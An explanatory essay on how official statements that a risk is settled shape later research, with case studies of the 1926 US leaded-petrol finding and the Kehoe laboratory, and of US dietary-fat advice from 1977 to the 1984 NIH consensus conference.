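# How official declarations that a risk is resolved shape later research on it

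## What it means to declare a risk resolved

An official declaration that a risk is resolved is a public statement by a government, an expert panel or a company that some danger is absent, understood or under control. Public bodies have made such declarations about fuel additives, foods, infectious diseases and vaccines, and more recently AI companies and governments have made them about artificial intelligence. Their usual purpose is to guide what people do about the danger. They may also change which projects researchers propose, which ones funders pay for, and how colleagues treat those who still disagree. This effect on research has had little study. *The impact of controversy on the production of scientific knowledge* (2015) reports that most research on scientific controversies concerns the use of science in policy, and much less concerns how the science is made.

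A "closure statement" is a public statement, by a body with authority, that a question about a risk no longer needs an answer. A scientist who privately thinks a question is settled has not made a closure statement, and neither has a blogger who says so in public, because funders and regulators defer to neither. A panel that publishes reassuring findings but asks for further studies has left the question open. Closure statements can be right or wrong, and many are right. The body doesn't have to ask anyone to stop work, since readers who hear that the question has been answered can decide for themselves that more work is unnecessary.

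Closure statements come in four kinds, which make different sorts of research look unnecessary.

| Kind | Example | Research that seems to lose its point |
|---|---|---|
| "It is safe" | A committee clears a fuel additive for general sale | Long-term studies of people who breathe it |
| "The cause is known" | A health ministry attributes a disease to diet | Tests of rival causes |
| "The remedy is known" | An agency announces that one insecticide will end an epidemic | Work on other remedies, and on how the insecticide might fail |
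| "The fear is unfounded" | A panel reports that a vaccine does not cause a particular condition | Further studies of that one link |

"It is safe" is the broadest of these claims, because it covers every harm a product might cause, including harms nobody has thought of yet. "The fear is unfounded" covers a single alleged harm, and a panel can establish it with far less evidence. "The cause is known" and "the remedy is known" both imply that the danger is real. If either claim is wrong, people keep trying to reduce the danger, but they address the wrong cause or use the wrong remedy.

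### Consensus and regulation

Scientific consensus means that most of the qualified researchers in a field agree. Unlike a closure statement, it has no author and seldom has an exact date. Researchers may agree for decades without any official body saying so, and a panel may announce an answer while the field is still divided. Official bodies also have reasons to make agreement look wider than it is. *Ten facts from critical and interpretive social sciences for environmental research* cites an analysis that found that IPBES, the intergovernmental expert body on biodiversity, tends to smooth over disagreements between different kinds of knowledge.

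The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had a formal procedure for producing agreement on disputed medical questions, called a consensus conference. An independent panel of 9 to 16 people spent about three days hearing evidence on a question and wrote a public statement answering it. NIH compared the panel to a court or jury, and did not present the panel's statements as government policy or as practice guidelines for doctors.

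"Consensus" here meant agreement within the panel. NIH excluded anyone with a known advocacy position and anyone associated with research that might come up, so scientists who had worked on the question could address the panel but not sit on it. Panels could publish minority opinions, but had done so only twice by 1989, when a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the programme. The committee's report, *Consensus Development at the NIH*, records this count and also lists earlier critics' complaints about hurried conclusions and submerged minority views. The committee did not test those complaints, but the rarity of minority opinions is reason enough not to assume that the field agreed whenever a panel did.

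A regulator, by contrast, has to decide what to do now. It may allow a chemical while studies continue, or ban one before anybody has proved harm. Its decision depends heavily on the burden of proof, the rule for which side must produce evidence before anything changes. If those who allege harm bear the burden, the regulator permits whatever nobody has shown to be dangerous, so the permit reflects that rule as much as the evidence.

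In 1983 the US National Research Council proposed strictly separating scientific work from policy decisions. Scientists would establish the facts and politicians would apply values to them, with information flowing only from scientists to politicians. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, a study of the long dispute over the sweetener saccharin, objects that the scheme left out the public and the specialised media, and ignored how all these groups influence one another. Officials must also be able to defend their decisions, and *Strategic science translation in emerging science* describes how this leads them to want indisputable evidence when the science can offer only provisional interpretations. A finding that present evidence does not justify a ban can then become, in public discussion, a finding that the product is safe. The 1926 US finding on leaded petrol shows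 how easily this can happen.

### How disputes end

The vocabulary for describing how scientific disputes end comes largely from the Hastings Project, a US programme that brought together more than thirty scholars between 1978 and 1982. Its main product was *Scientific Controversies* (1987), a collection edited by Engelhardt and Caplan, who wanted to distinguish disputes settled by negotiation or political process from those settled by appeal to facts and observations.

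One contributor, the philosopher Ernan McMullin, distinguished three kinds of ending, which Vallverdú summarises. In resolution, evidence and argument settle the matter. In closure, as McMullin uses the term, something other than evidence ends the dispute, such as a new law or a court ruling. In abandonment, the participants gradually leave and forget the question without a ruling. Engelhardt used "closure" more broadly, for the conclusion of a controversy by any route, and most scholars in the field have followed him. The broad sense is also more practical, because an observer can often see that a dispute has stopped long before finding out why. In this sense, resolution is one kind of closure, and endings through authority, procedure or loss of funds are others.

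Tom Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, another chapter of the same book, was wary of the ordinary word "closure" because it blurs this distinction. People use it both for controversies that end in a final resolution and for those that end short of both resolution and truth. Beauchamp therefore compared several senses of the term and stipulated one of his own, from which he developed a policy for settling moral disputes. In every sense he considered, closure is an outcome, whereas a closure statement is an attempt to bring that outcome about or a report that it has come about. The attempt can fail, since researchers may ignore the statement and continue their work.

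Deciding which kind of ending has occurred is harder than defining the kinds. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, show this with a dispute over vitamin C. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more a day could control or palliate cancer. Cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran randomised trials in 1979 and 1985, both with negative results. On a positivist account, which starts from the orthodox scientific view, the trials refuted the claim and the scientific dispute ended in resolution, although Pauling kept promoting the treatment in public. On a constructivist account, which looks for social causes on both sides, the Mayo researchers built the trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug should work, and the medical establishment then denied Pauling a platform and blocked further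 trials, arguing that the treatment had already failed an objective test.

Martin and Richards wrote these accounts to illustrate ways of studying controversy, so neither is a finding about vitamin C. But both fit the same public record of two negative trials and a claimant who would not accept them. A historian choosing between them would need to know whether the trials tested the claim fairly, and whether anyone proposed further trials and was refused.

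*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research by themselves, sets a stricter test for resolution. A result counts as scientifically closed only if it holds up under several competing scientific aims, passes validation by people outside the process that produced it, and is accepted in its field. A finished report or a good score on one measure is not enough. The test applies equally well to human committees. A committee may correctly report that a question has met all three conditions, but its announcement does not satisfy any of them.

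### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

Many declarations that a risk is resolved rest on studies that looked for harm and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the studies were to detect the harm if it existed.

Suppose that a chemical causes a disease in one of every 1,000 people who use it, and that nobody gets the disease in any other way. Researchers follow 300 users. The chance that none of them gets the disease is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, so roughly three in four such studies will report no cases, even though the chemical would cause 10,000 cases among ten million users. A reader who initially thought harm and safety equally likely should still put the probability of harm at about 43 per cent after a study of 300 users with no cases, but at only about 5 per cent after a study of 3,000 with none. Researchers would describe both results as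 "no evidence of harm", although only the larger study comes close to showing that the chemical is harmless.

Most diseases have other causes too, which makes detection harder. If 1 per cent of people develop a disease anyway and the chemical raises the figure to 1.5 per cent, a comparison of 300 users with 300 non-users would find about four or five cases against three, a gap that chance often produces. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group. No study can show that a harm is exactly zero. A good study gives an upper limit on the harm, and it provides useful evidence of no harm if that limit is too low to worry about.

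Even very large studies can fail to rule out a small effect. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published an analysis by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat of 35,561 Californians who had never smoked and whose spouses' smoking habits were known. They reported that their results did not support a causal link between second-hand smoke and deaths from tobacco-related disease, "although they do not rule out a small effect". A spouse's habits are a rough guide to how much smoke a person breathes, and rough measurement tends to hide real effects. The journal's cover read "Passive smoking may not kill" and omitted the caveat about a small effect. *Silencing science* (Ungar and Bray, 2005), a study of the reaction to the paper, notes that an accompanying editorial warned against overemphasising the negative findings.

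### From a closure statement to a lasting error

If closure statements sometimes rest on weak evidence, some of them will be wrong. The concern about their effect on research can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A closure statement lowers the reward that a researcher can expect from studying the question.
2. Funders, journals and researchers respond to the lower reward.
3. As a result, little new evidence appears.
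4. An error in the statement therefore lasts longer than it otherwise would.

The expected reward in premise 1 is roughly the chance that a study will produce something colleagues regard as new, multiplied by the credit for doing so, minus the drawbacks of doing the work. A closure statement lowers the chance if colleagues now regard the answer as known. It can also add a drawback, since anyone who reopens the matter may look like a crank. But a confident statement might also attract ambitious researchers, because overturning an official verdict can make a career. Some official statements are meant to encourage research. Where the evidence was too weak for a consensus conference, NIH held a "State-of-the-Science" conference in the same format, and its panel recommended directions for future studies. *Challenges and opportunities for assisted regional ecosystem adaptation*, a review of efforts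 to help ecosystems such as the Great Barrier Reef cope with climate change, warns that open disputes among scientists can discourage researchers from entering the field and investors from funding it. In such a field, a statement that ended the dispute might attract funding.

Premise 2 fails if grants and publications continue at their old rate after a statement, or if they had begun to fall well before it. The second-hand smoke paper is a small piece of evidence against the premise, because a leading journal published it despite a firm medical consensus. The aftermath is some evidence for the premise. Ungar and Bray counted 134 responses on the journal's website, some demanding a retraction or an apology, and the editors took the exceptional step of releasing the paper's peer reviews. An editor who has been through that may hesitate to publish a similar paper, though one episode cannot show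 whether editors in general do.

Premise 3 would be wrong wherever evidence emerges without anyone studying the question directly. Routine surveillance, such as a cancer registry or a count of infected cattle, can reveal a mistake that no funded researcher was looking for. Researchers in neighbouring fields, or in countries where the declaration had no influence, may also find it.

Premise 4 depends on the quality of the missing studies as well as their number. If five independent studies a year each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing an error, the error lasts two years on average. With only one such study a year, it lasts ten. But if the studies are so small that each has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing the error, it lasts twenty years on average even with five studies a year, mainly because of how the studies are designed. If the statement is correct, there is no error to prolong,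 and the missing studies would have confirmed a known answer or added to manufactured doubt, meaning disagreement that somebody pays for or stages to delay action on a well-supported finding.

All four premises are hard to test because nobody can observe the research that scientists would have done without the official statement. Publications may fall after a statement because of the statement, or because scientists were already losing interest in the question. Comparing questions that received a statement with questions that did not is little better, because official bodies choose their subjects. NIH, for instance, looked for topics of public health importance on which scientists disagreed but evidence was available, according to *Consensus Development at the NIH*. Research on such topics could easily have followed a different course from research on other topics even without a conference.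 Comparing countries helps only if scientists in one country ignore announcements in another.

Archives can provide limited evidence of how an official declaration affected research funding. A grant rejection that cites the declaration, or a referee's report that describes the question as settled, is direct evidence that a funder responded to it. But there is no such record of researchers who read the declaration and never applied.

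## Leaded petrol: a finding of safety that left the research to industry

In 1928 Robert Kehoe, the physician in charge of health research for the makers of leaded petrol, explained why the US government was not paying for more of that research. He wrote that an official investigation had found no evidence of immediate danger, so further studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), a history of the dispute, quotes the passage, which is rare written evidence linking an official finding to a change in who paid for research. But Kehoe's laboratory gained from the change, and the committee that made the finding had asked for more research at public expense.

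### From the factory deaths to the official finding

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that stops engines from knocking when added to petrol at about one part per thousand. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl, which avoided the word "lead". When the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked about the effects on health, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

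In late October 1924, workers who made undiluted tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to suffer tremors and hallucinations. Within days, five of the 49 men were dead and 35 had severe symptoms, by Rosner and Markowitz's count, and reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released the results of animal experiments and described the danger to the public from exhaust as remote. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the additive, the right to approve any paper before publication.

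The deaths proved that the concentrated compound was dangerous to make, but did not show whether the diluted fuel would harm drivers, garage workers or people in the street. Some who gave early warnings confused the two risks. Kovarik notes in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the fuel's best-known critic, at first believed that the public would be exposed to the concentrated compound.

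Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, convened industry, labour and public health experts in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January 1926, and resolved that the investigation should be paid for only with public money.

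A U.S. Public Health Service team had about seven months for its study. It examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages still had supplies of the additive. The service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the method. Of the 252 men, 77 drove cars that ran on leaded petrol and 57 worked in garages, filling stations or delivery trucks that handled it. The comparison group was 36 drivers and 21 garage workers and petrol handlers who used ordinary petrol. The other 61 men came from two factories with a known lead-dust hazard, and the team included them to check that its tests could detect lead poisoning. Only the doctor who took the men's work histories knew which group each man belonged to. The examiners looked for symptoms, counted blood cells with the speckling that lead can cause, and measured lead in the men's faeces.

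The investigators found no decisive sign of lead poisoning in the men who used leaded petrol, although they did find it in the factory workers. Drivers who used leaded petrol excreted practically the same amount of lead as drivers who did not. However, dust from the floor of the Dayton garage that used leaded petrol contained about 4.5 milligrams of lead per gram, compared with about 2 milligrams in the garage that did not.

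In their report of 17 January 1926, printed in the same bulletin, committee members Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) wrote that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided its distribution and use were properly regulated. But they cautioned that they had studied few people, with a median exposure of about two years, and that lead poisoning can take much longer to develop. Widespread use, they added, might create conditions very different from those in Dayton and Cincinnati, and longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body led to chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They therefore wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for the money to continue it.

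The study's small size justified this caution. If leaded petrol had poisoned 2 per cent of similarly exposed people within two years, or 20,000 in every million, a study of 134 exposed men would have had about a one-in-fifteen chance of finding no cases. The study also included only adult men, so it could not measure the risk to children, who later proved to be the most sensitive to lead.

There was also no good estimate of how much lead the public would breathe. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which could not find 70 per cent of the lead in the exhaust and inferred that it had stayed in the engine. Reid Hunt, a committee member from Harvard, used these figures to tentatively estimate about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of street air. Henderson had assumed that all the lead left the engine, and his estimate in the conference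 proceedings works out at 100 micrograms or more. US city air contained more than 1 microgram in the 1960s, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998). Growing traffic accounts for some of the difference from Hunt's figure, but Henderson's figure seems to have been much too high for ordinary city air. Only street measurements could have settled the question, and these were part of the follow-up that the committee wanted.

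### How the caveat was lost

A second public conference unanimously adopted the report on 19 January 1926. It also resolved that the Public Health Service should receive enough money to investigate industrial hazards thoroughly. Although the committee had asked for further studies, other people treated its report as a declaration that the risk was settled.

The *American Journal of Public Health* titled its editorial on the report "Ethyl gasoline given clean bill thus far", and "thus far" at least hinted at the committee's doubts. Nriagu writes that many other accounts presented the outcome simply as a clean bill of health, although the committee had neither stated nor implied that the fuel was safe. Sales resumed in June. By September Sparks (1926) was mocking the general relief in *Ethyl Gas*, an article in the communist newspaper the *Daily Worker*: "They had an investigation and now everything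 is sitting pretty."

Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes stronger claims by later official bodies. A British government committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming, and concluded in 1930 that widespread use of the fuel would not endanger even police officers on traffic duty. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business competition, ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the general public. This closure statement had no caveat, although in the ten years since the US committee's report the Public Health Service had done none of the long-term studies that might have justified it.

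It is less clear who decided against those studies. Nriagu writes that the Public Health Service refused to fund them, but his evidence is Kehoe's 1928 explanation, as Rosner and Markowitz quote it. Kehoe wrote only that "it was thought" that industry should pay, under the Service's supervision, and did not say who thought so. The Service may also have had little choice. Henderson told the 1925 conference that, as he understood the law, the Surgeon General could not order an investigation that cost government money without a special act of Congress. A letter in which Cumming asked for the money, or explained why he would not ask, would be much better evidence than Kehoe's account.

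### Kehoe's rule on the burden of proof

The committee had looked for grounds to prohibit the fuel, so the fuel's critics had to prove harm. Kehoe had argued for this burden of proof at the 1925 conference. If anyone could show that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public, he said, the company would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a valuable product because of mere opinions. The historian Alan Loeb later called this the Kehoe rule.

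Several doctors at the conference wanted the opposite rule. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all US petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. Aub said that with so much at stake, somebody should first prove that it was not poisonous. This rule would have delayed sales until there was evidence of safety, rather than exposing the public in the meantime.

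| Rule | If the fuel is harmless | If the fuel is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sell until someone proves harm (Kehoe) | The seller keeps its sales and nobody is hurt | The seller keeps its sales until the proof arrives, and the public suffers the harm |
| Withhold until someone proves safety (Aub) | The seller loses sales, and drivers do without the fuel, until the proof arrives | The fuel stays off the market and the public avoids the harm |

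Loeb pointed out, in a passage that Nriagu quotes, that Kehoe's rule let the company sell the fuel whether or not it was harmful. If it was harmful, proof would take a long time, because chronic lead poisoning develops slowly and lead reaches people from many sources. No law enforced the promise to withdraw the fuel. The rule also gave the seller a reason to avoid looking for harm, since sales would stop only if somebody found it.

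The critics' rule also had a problem. Henderson had been willing to study the additive only if nobody put it into general use without "absolute proof" of safety, which no study can provide. J. F. Cole made a similar point in defence of leaded petrol in 1975, arguing that society would suffer immeasurably if it restricted everything whose safety was uncertain. A practical version of the rule would require only a study that ruled out any risk above an agreed maximum. Even that was more than many public health experts wanted in 1925. According to Rosner and Markowitz, most did not support a ban without definite evidence that the fuel was hurting people.

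Society would have lost less by waiting if something other than lead could stop engines from knocking. In a 1922 paper, Midgley described alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock, but in April 1925 he declared that no known material other than lead would do the job. Kovarik found company memos about such alternatives from both before and after the conference. C.-E. A. Winslow, a Yale public health professor on the committee, wanted its report to recommend an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but the final version left this out.

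### The Kettering Laboratory

Kehoe's rule made the future of leaded petrol depend on research, and after 1926 the companies that sold it paid for nearly all of that research. General Motors had hired Kehoe in 1924 to investigate the hazards at its plants. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, the chemical company that made much of the additive, later gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The laboratory was named after Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research. Kehoe directed it and was also Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him one dollar a year, and industry paid the rest of his salary.

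In *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak state that their laboratory's staff had been investigating leaded petrol since 1924 and had reported to the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1925, 1927 and 1928. In an undated letter to his university's president, Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source of new information on health standards for lead. He told a US Senate hearing in 1966 that it had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the manufacturers.

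Much of this work measured how much lead people took in and excreted. Kehoe's staff sampled blood, urine, faeces, food and air. In some experiments, volunteers ate or breathed fixed amounts of lead for months or years. Kehoe concluded that the body eventually gets rid of as much lead as it absorbs, and that lead does no harm below a threshold. He put this threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, and doctors used his figure to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

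These experiments could show how much lead an adult absorbed before obvious symptoms appeared. But nobody was testing children's intelligence, so even much more research of the same kind would not have shown whether smaller amounts lowered it slightly, and would have left the most important error uncorrected.

### The error about "natural" lead

Kehoe also needed to know how much lead was in the bodies of people who never came near the additive. For the 1925 conference he collected samples from men in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Results were ready for only ten of the 64 men, but all ten showed lead. Aub disputed that this was normal. He had analysed bones from 26 amputees and found no lead in 19. Most of the other seven had been exposed to lead earlier.

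Kehoe later tried a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry, and again found lead in everyone's samples. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and that the amounts he had found must be harmless.

Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains why these comparisons failed. The Mexican villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead. In another study, Kehoe's "unexposed" group were Dayton plant employees who did not handle the additive but worked in the same contaminated buildings. Both groups had amounts of lead that were ordinary for their polluted surroundings. A substance may also do some harm even if it has always been in the body.

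A contaminated comparison group can hide a large effect. Suppose people in an unpolluted world would carry 1 unit of lead, most people in a modern city carry 100, and garage workers carry 110. Researchers who compare garage workers with other city residents will find only 10 per cent more lead in the garage workers, and probably no difference in health. They cannot tell from this comparison whether the first 100 units have already made both groups ill.

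Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the error while trying to determine the age of the Earth. This required precise lead measurements, but lead from the air, his equipment and his hair kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and realised that other scientists had been measuring contamination. In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. By his figures, city air contained about 2,000 times as much lead as pre-industrial air. He proposed calling such levels "typical" instead of "normal", so that nobody would assume they were natural or safe. Later samples from polar ice and deep-sea sediment supported him.

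Patterson's results mean that both sides were wrong in 1925. Kehoe was right that people with no special exposure carried lead, and Aub's methods were probably not sensitive enough to detect it. The government's own investigators also found lead in drivers who used ordinary petrol and in ten employees of a Public Health Service laboratory, which the committee put down to unknown or accidental exposures. The obvious next step was to find the source of the lead, but the public investigation ended there.

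### What journals published

The best-documented abuse of a scientific journal in this case came about ten months before the official committee reported, so the committee's finding cannot have caused it. Early in 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* published an unsigned editorial reporting that evidence from around the country supported the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public. Rosner and Markowitz traced it to Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who sat on the journal's editorial committee and was also a consultant to Ethyl. An official at the Bureau of Mines had encouraged him to answer the Bureau's critics. In a private letter that May, Hayhurst agreed with a colleague that lead had no place in the human body, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

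After 1926 few unwelcome results were published, mainly, it seems, because few independent scientists were producing any. Threats also discouraged some of those who did. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered to support his research, threatened to sue him when he refused, and the work went no further.

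In 1965, nearly 40 years after the official finding, a leading journal, *Archives of Environmental Health*, published Patterson's direct challenge to the accepted view, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man". The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the biology but recommended publication so that everyone could see the paper's faults. Some toxicologists attacked the editor for accepting it.

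### What happened to the critics

Henderson's troubles also began before the finding. He turned down an offer from General Motors to study the additive because it would not have given him enough independence, and later declined to join the Bureau of Mines investigation because General Motors was paying for it. Soon afterwards he lost long-standing contracts with the Bureau and Standard Oil. Needleman and Gee call this harassment. The timing supports their claim, although they do not report what reasons, if any, the Bureau and Standard Oil gave.

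In a 1992 letter to Herbert Needleman, Patterson described a visit more than 25 years earlier from Ethyl representatives who tried to "buy me out" with research money. He replied with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day prove that the company was poisoning people. By his account, the Public Health Service afterwards did not renew his contract, and he lost another with the American Petroleum Institute. Members of his university's board of trustees also tried to have him fired. The loss of the Public Health Service contract suggests that a critic could lose public money as well as industry money, but the letter does not establish why the Service let the contract end.

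Official panels could also exclude critics. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, to review the health effects of lead in air. The organisers left out Patterson and three other prominent scientists who considered lead dangerous, made Kehoe a consultant, and asked a DuPont scientist to draft two important sections. Patterson served on the Academy's next panel on lead and added a chapter to its 1980 report explaining where he disagreed with it.

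Needleman, a physician who studied lead in children, wrote about the history of the dispute and was also one of its targets. He and his colleagues measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 schoolchildren and reported in 1979 that children with more lead had lower IQs. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data. Advisers to the EPA dismissed the accusation. The National Institutes of Health opened another inquiry in 1991, and Kovarik traces the idea for it to a law firm that represented Ethyl. The inquiry cleared Needleman, who said that such treatment might frighten younger scientists away from studying commercial products. By then many other researchers had confirmed his results, so the campaign looks more like manufactured doubt than an ordinary scientific disagreement.

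### Was industry money the real cause?

Most of these events can be explained without the committee's report. General Motors had paid for the Bureau of Mines experiments and hired Kehoe before 1926. Hayhurst's editorial and the end of Henderson's contracts also came before then. The attacks on Needleman came after the government had turned against leaded petrol, so they cannot have depended on official reassurance either.

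The Public Health Service was already reluctant to investigate long before anyone cleared the fuel. In 1922 an assistant surgeon general proposed experiments on the additive, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and would have little practical use. He recommended relying on industry for data, as the Service did again after 1926.

But in 1925 the government paid for an investigation even though the companies were already willing to finance research. The conference rejected their money because nobody would have trusted the results. By 1928 that objection no longer prevailed. The committee had reported, and the factory deaths were more than three years in the past. Either change could have reduced the pressure for public spending, but of the two, Kehoe mentioned only the report.

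The finding also helped industry pay for the research. Ethyl had stopped selling the additive while the committee worked, and the report allowed sales to resume. If the committee had advised waiting for a longer study, the company would have had much less income to support a laboratory.

In its 1972 report, the Academy's panel found no conclusive evidence that lead in air at concentrations below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood, and the industry advertised this as a finding of safety. This time research continued. Federal money for studies of lead in children had returned in 1970, for the first time on any scale since 1925. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and in 1979 Needleman published his study of children's teeth.

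Much else had changed by 1972. Scientists had read Patterson's paper, Congress had passed the Clean Air Act, and General Motors wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters it planned to fit to new cars. Still, the comparison suggests that an official reassurance does the most damage when it removes the case for public funding and the only other source of money is a company with a product to protect. The 1926 committee had tried to prevent this by asking Congress for money, but it could not provide the money itself.

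## Dietary fat: official advice issued while scientists disagreed

In January 1977 Senator George McGovern presented a report advising Americans to eat less fat, sugar and salt. "The public wants some guidance, wants to know the truth," he told reporters. A government can give useful guidance before scientists know the truth, and often has to, but people who hear official advice may assume that the science is settled. The advice to eat less fat was openly disputed at first. By 1984 an official panel was presenting much of the case for it as proven, although the most important new evidence had come from a drug trial.

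The dispute was about the diet-heart hypothesis, which holds that saturated fat, plentiful in butter, cheese and fatty meat, raises blood cholesterol, and that high blood cholesterol causes coronary heart disease by helping to clog the arteries that supply the heart. If so, replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, plentiful in corn and soya oil, should prevent heart attacks. In 1961 the American Heart Association, a medical charity, recommended this change to people who had already had a heart attack. Leng (2018) points out in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* that no randomised trial had yet tested whether the change helped such patients.

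The hypothesis is about the type of fat people eat, so advice to eat less fat of every type needs a separate justification. Later evidence supported changing the type of fat and eating less fat overall to very different degrees.

### The case for advising early

McGovern presented *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs. Its six goals included cutting total fat from about 40 to 30 per cent of calories, saturated fat to about 10 per cent, and cholesterol in food to about 300 milligrams a day. The committee's staff admitted that the goals might be controversial, because they relied mainly on associations between diets and disease rates, and they expected "honest professional disagreement". They also recommended more federal money for nutrition research, so the report did not declare the question resolved.

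Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who advised the staff, did not claim to have proof either. He told reporters that the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?" He argued that nobody had designed the American diet for health and that people who ate it had high rates of heart disease. He could identify no risks in eating less meat, fat, sugar and salt. Hegsted put the burden of proof on those who defended existing habits, whereas Kehoe had wanted critics of leaded petrol to prove harm before anything changed.

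This reasoning can justify advice even if the theory behind it is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new diet would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a 70 per cent chance that it would prevent none and cause 100. On average, the diet would prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 70, so recommending it makes sense. But if the diet would cause 500 deaths when the theory is wrong, it would cause 350 on average, more than it prevents.

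Hegsted's case therefore depended on his confidence that the change was safe. But the American Medical Association told the committee that the evidence of benefit was inconclusive and that the goals might do harm. Edward Ahrens, a Rockefeller University physician who studied cholesterol, testified that advising the public to change its diet in the hope of preventing heart disease was "premature, hence unwise".

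Whether the advice was safe depended on what people ate instead. Many replaced butter with margarine made from partially hydrogenated oil, which contained trans fats. These fats raise blood cholesterol too, and in 2002 the National Academies concluded that people should eat as little industrial trans fat as possible. Manufacturers had been selling products made from partially hydrogenated oil since 1911, so official advice can explain only part of their popularity.

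### How the doubts dropped out

In December 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs published a second edition of its dietary goals, after collecting 869 pages of comments. The committee now described each target as the centre of a range, such as 8 to 12 per cent of calories for saturated fat. Three of its senators, Charles Percy, Richard Schweiker and Edward Zorinsky, added a foreword about the "lack of consensus" among scientists. They quoted Robert Levy, director of the government's heart institute, who had observed "bona fide scientific people coming out on both sides of the issue". They also noted that Canada's health department had just decided that most people did not need to limit cholesterol in their food.

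The senators expected many readers to see only the two pages that listed the goals and recommended foods. They wanted those pages to state in bold print that the value of dietary change "remains controversial". Their warning appeared in the foreword instead.

In February 1980 the agriculture and health departments issued the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. IDEA Fit's *Lessons From 40 years of Dietary Guidelines for Americans* gives one of its seven recommendations as "Avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol". The recommendation did not specify an amount, and the departments acknowledged in the accompanying text that there was controversy over what healthy people should do.

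Three months later the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences, which set the country's recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals, published *Toward Healthful Diets*. The board advised healthy people to avoid becoming overweight, but saw no need for them to limit cholesterol in food and rejected a single set of fat targets for the whole population. Critics soon pointed out that some board members consulted for food companies, including egg producers.

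The board and the departments disagreed about the evidence and about when to give advice. The board wanted a demonstrated benefit before telling healthy people to change their diets, while the departments thought a probable benefit was enough. In its 1989 report *Diet and Health*, the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, described a continuing debate over "how much and what kind of evidence justifies giving dietary advice". By then the council had shifted to recommending limits on fat, saturated fat and cholesterol.

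In December 1984, the independent panel of an NIH consensus conference issued the clearest statement that the question was settled. In *Consensus conference. Lowering blood cholesterol to prevent heart disease* (1985), the panel declared it established beyond a reasonable doubt that lowering a definitely elevated blood cholesterol level reduces the risk of heart attack. It also recommended that everyone older than two get no more than 30 per cent of calories from fat and less than 10 per cent from saturated fat.

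The strongest new evidence was the Coronary Primary Prevention Trial. Its researchers gave 3,806 middle-aged men with very high cholesterol a placebo or the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine. After about seven years, 8.6 per cent of the men on the placebo had suffered a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 7.0 per cent of those on the drug. This supported treating such men with the drug. To recommend a diet for women, children and men with ordinary cholesterol, the panel had to assume that lowering cholesterol by diet would work in the same way and that people at lower risk would benefit too.

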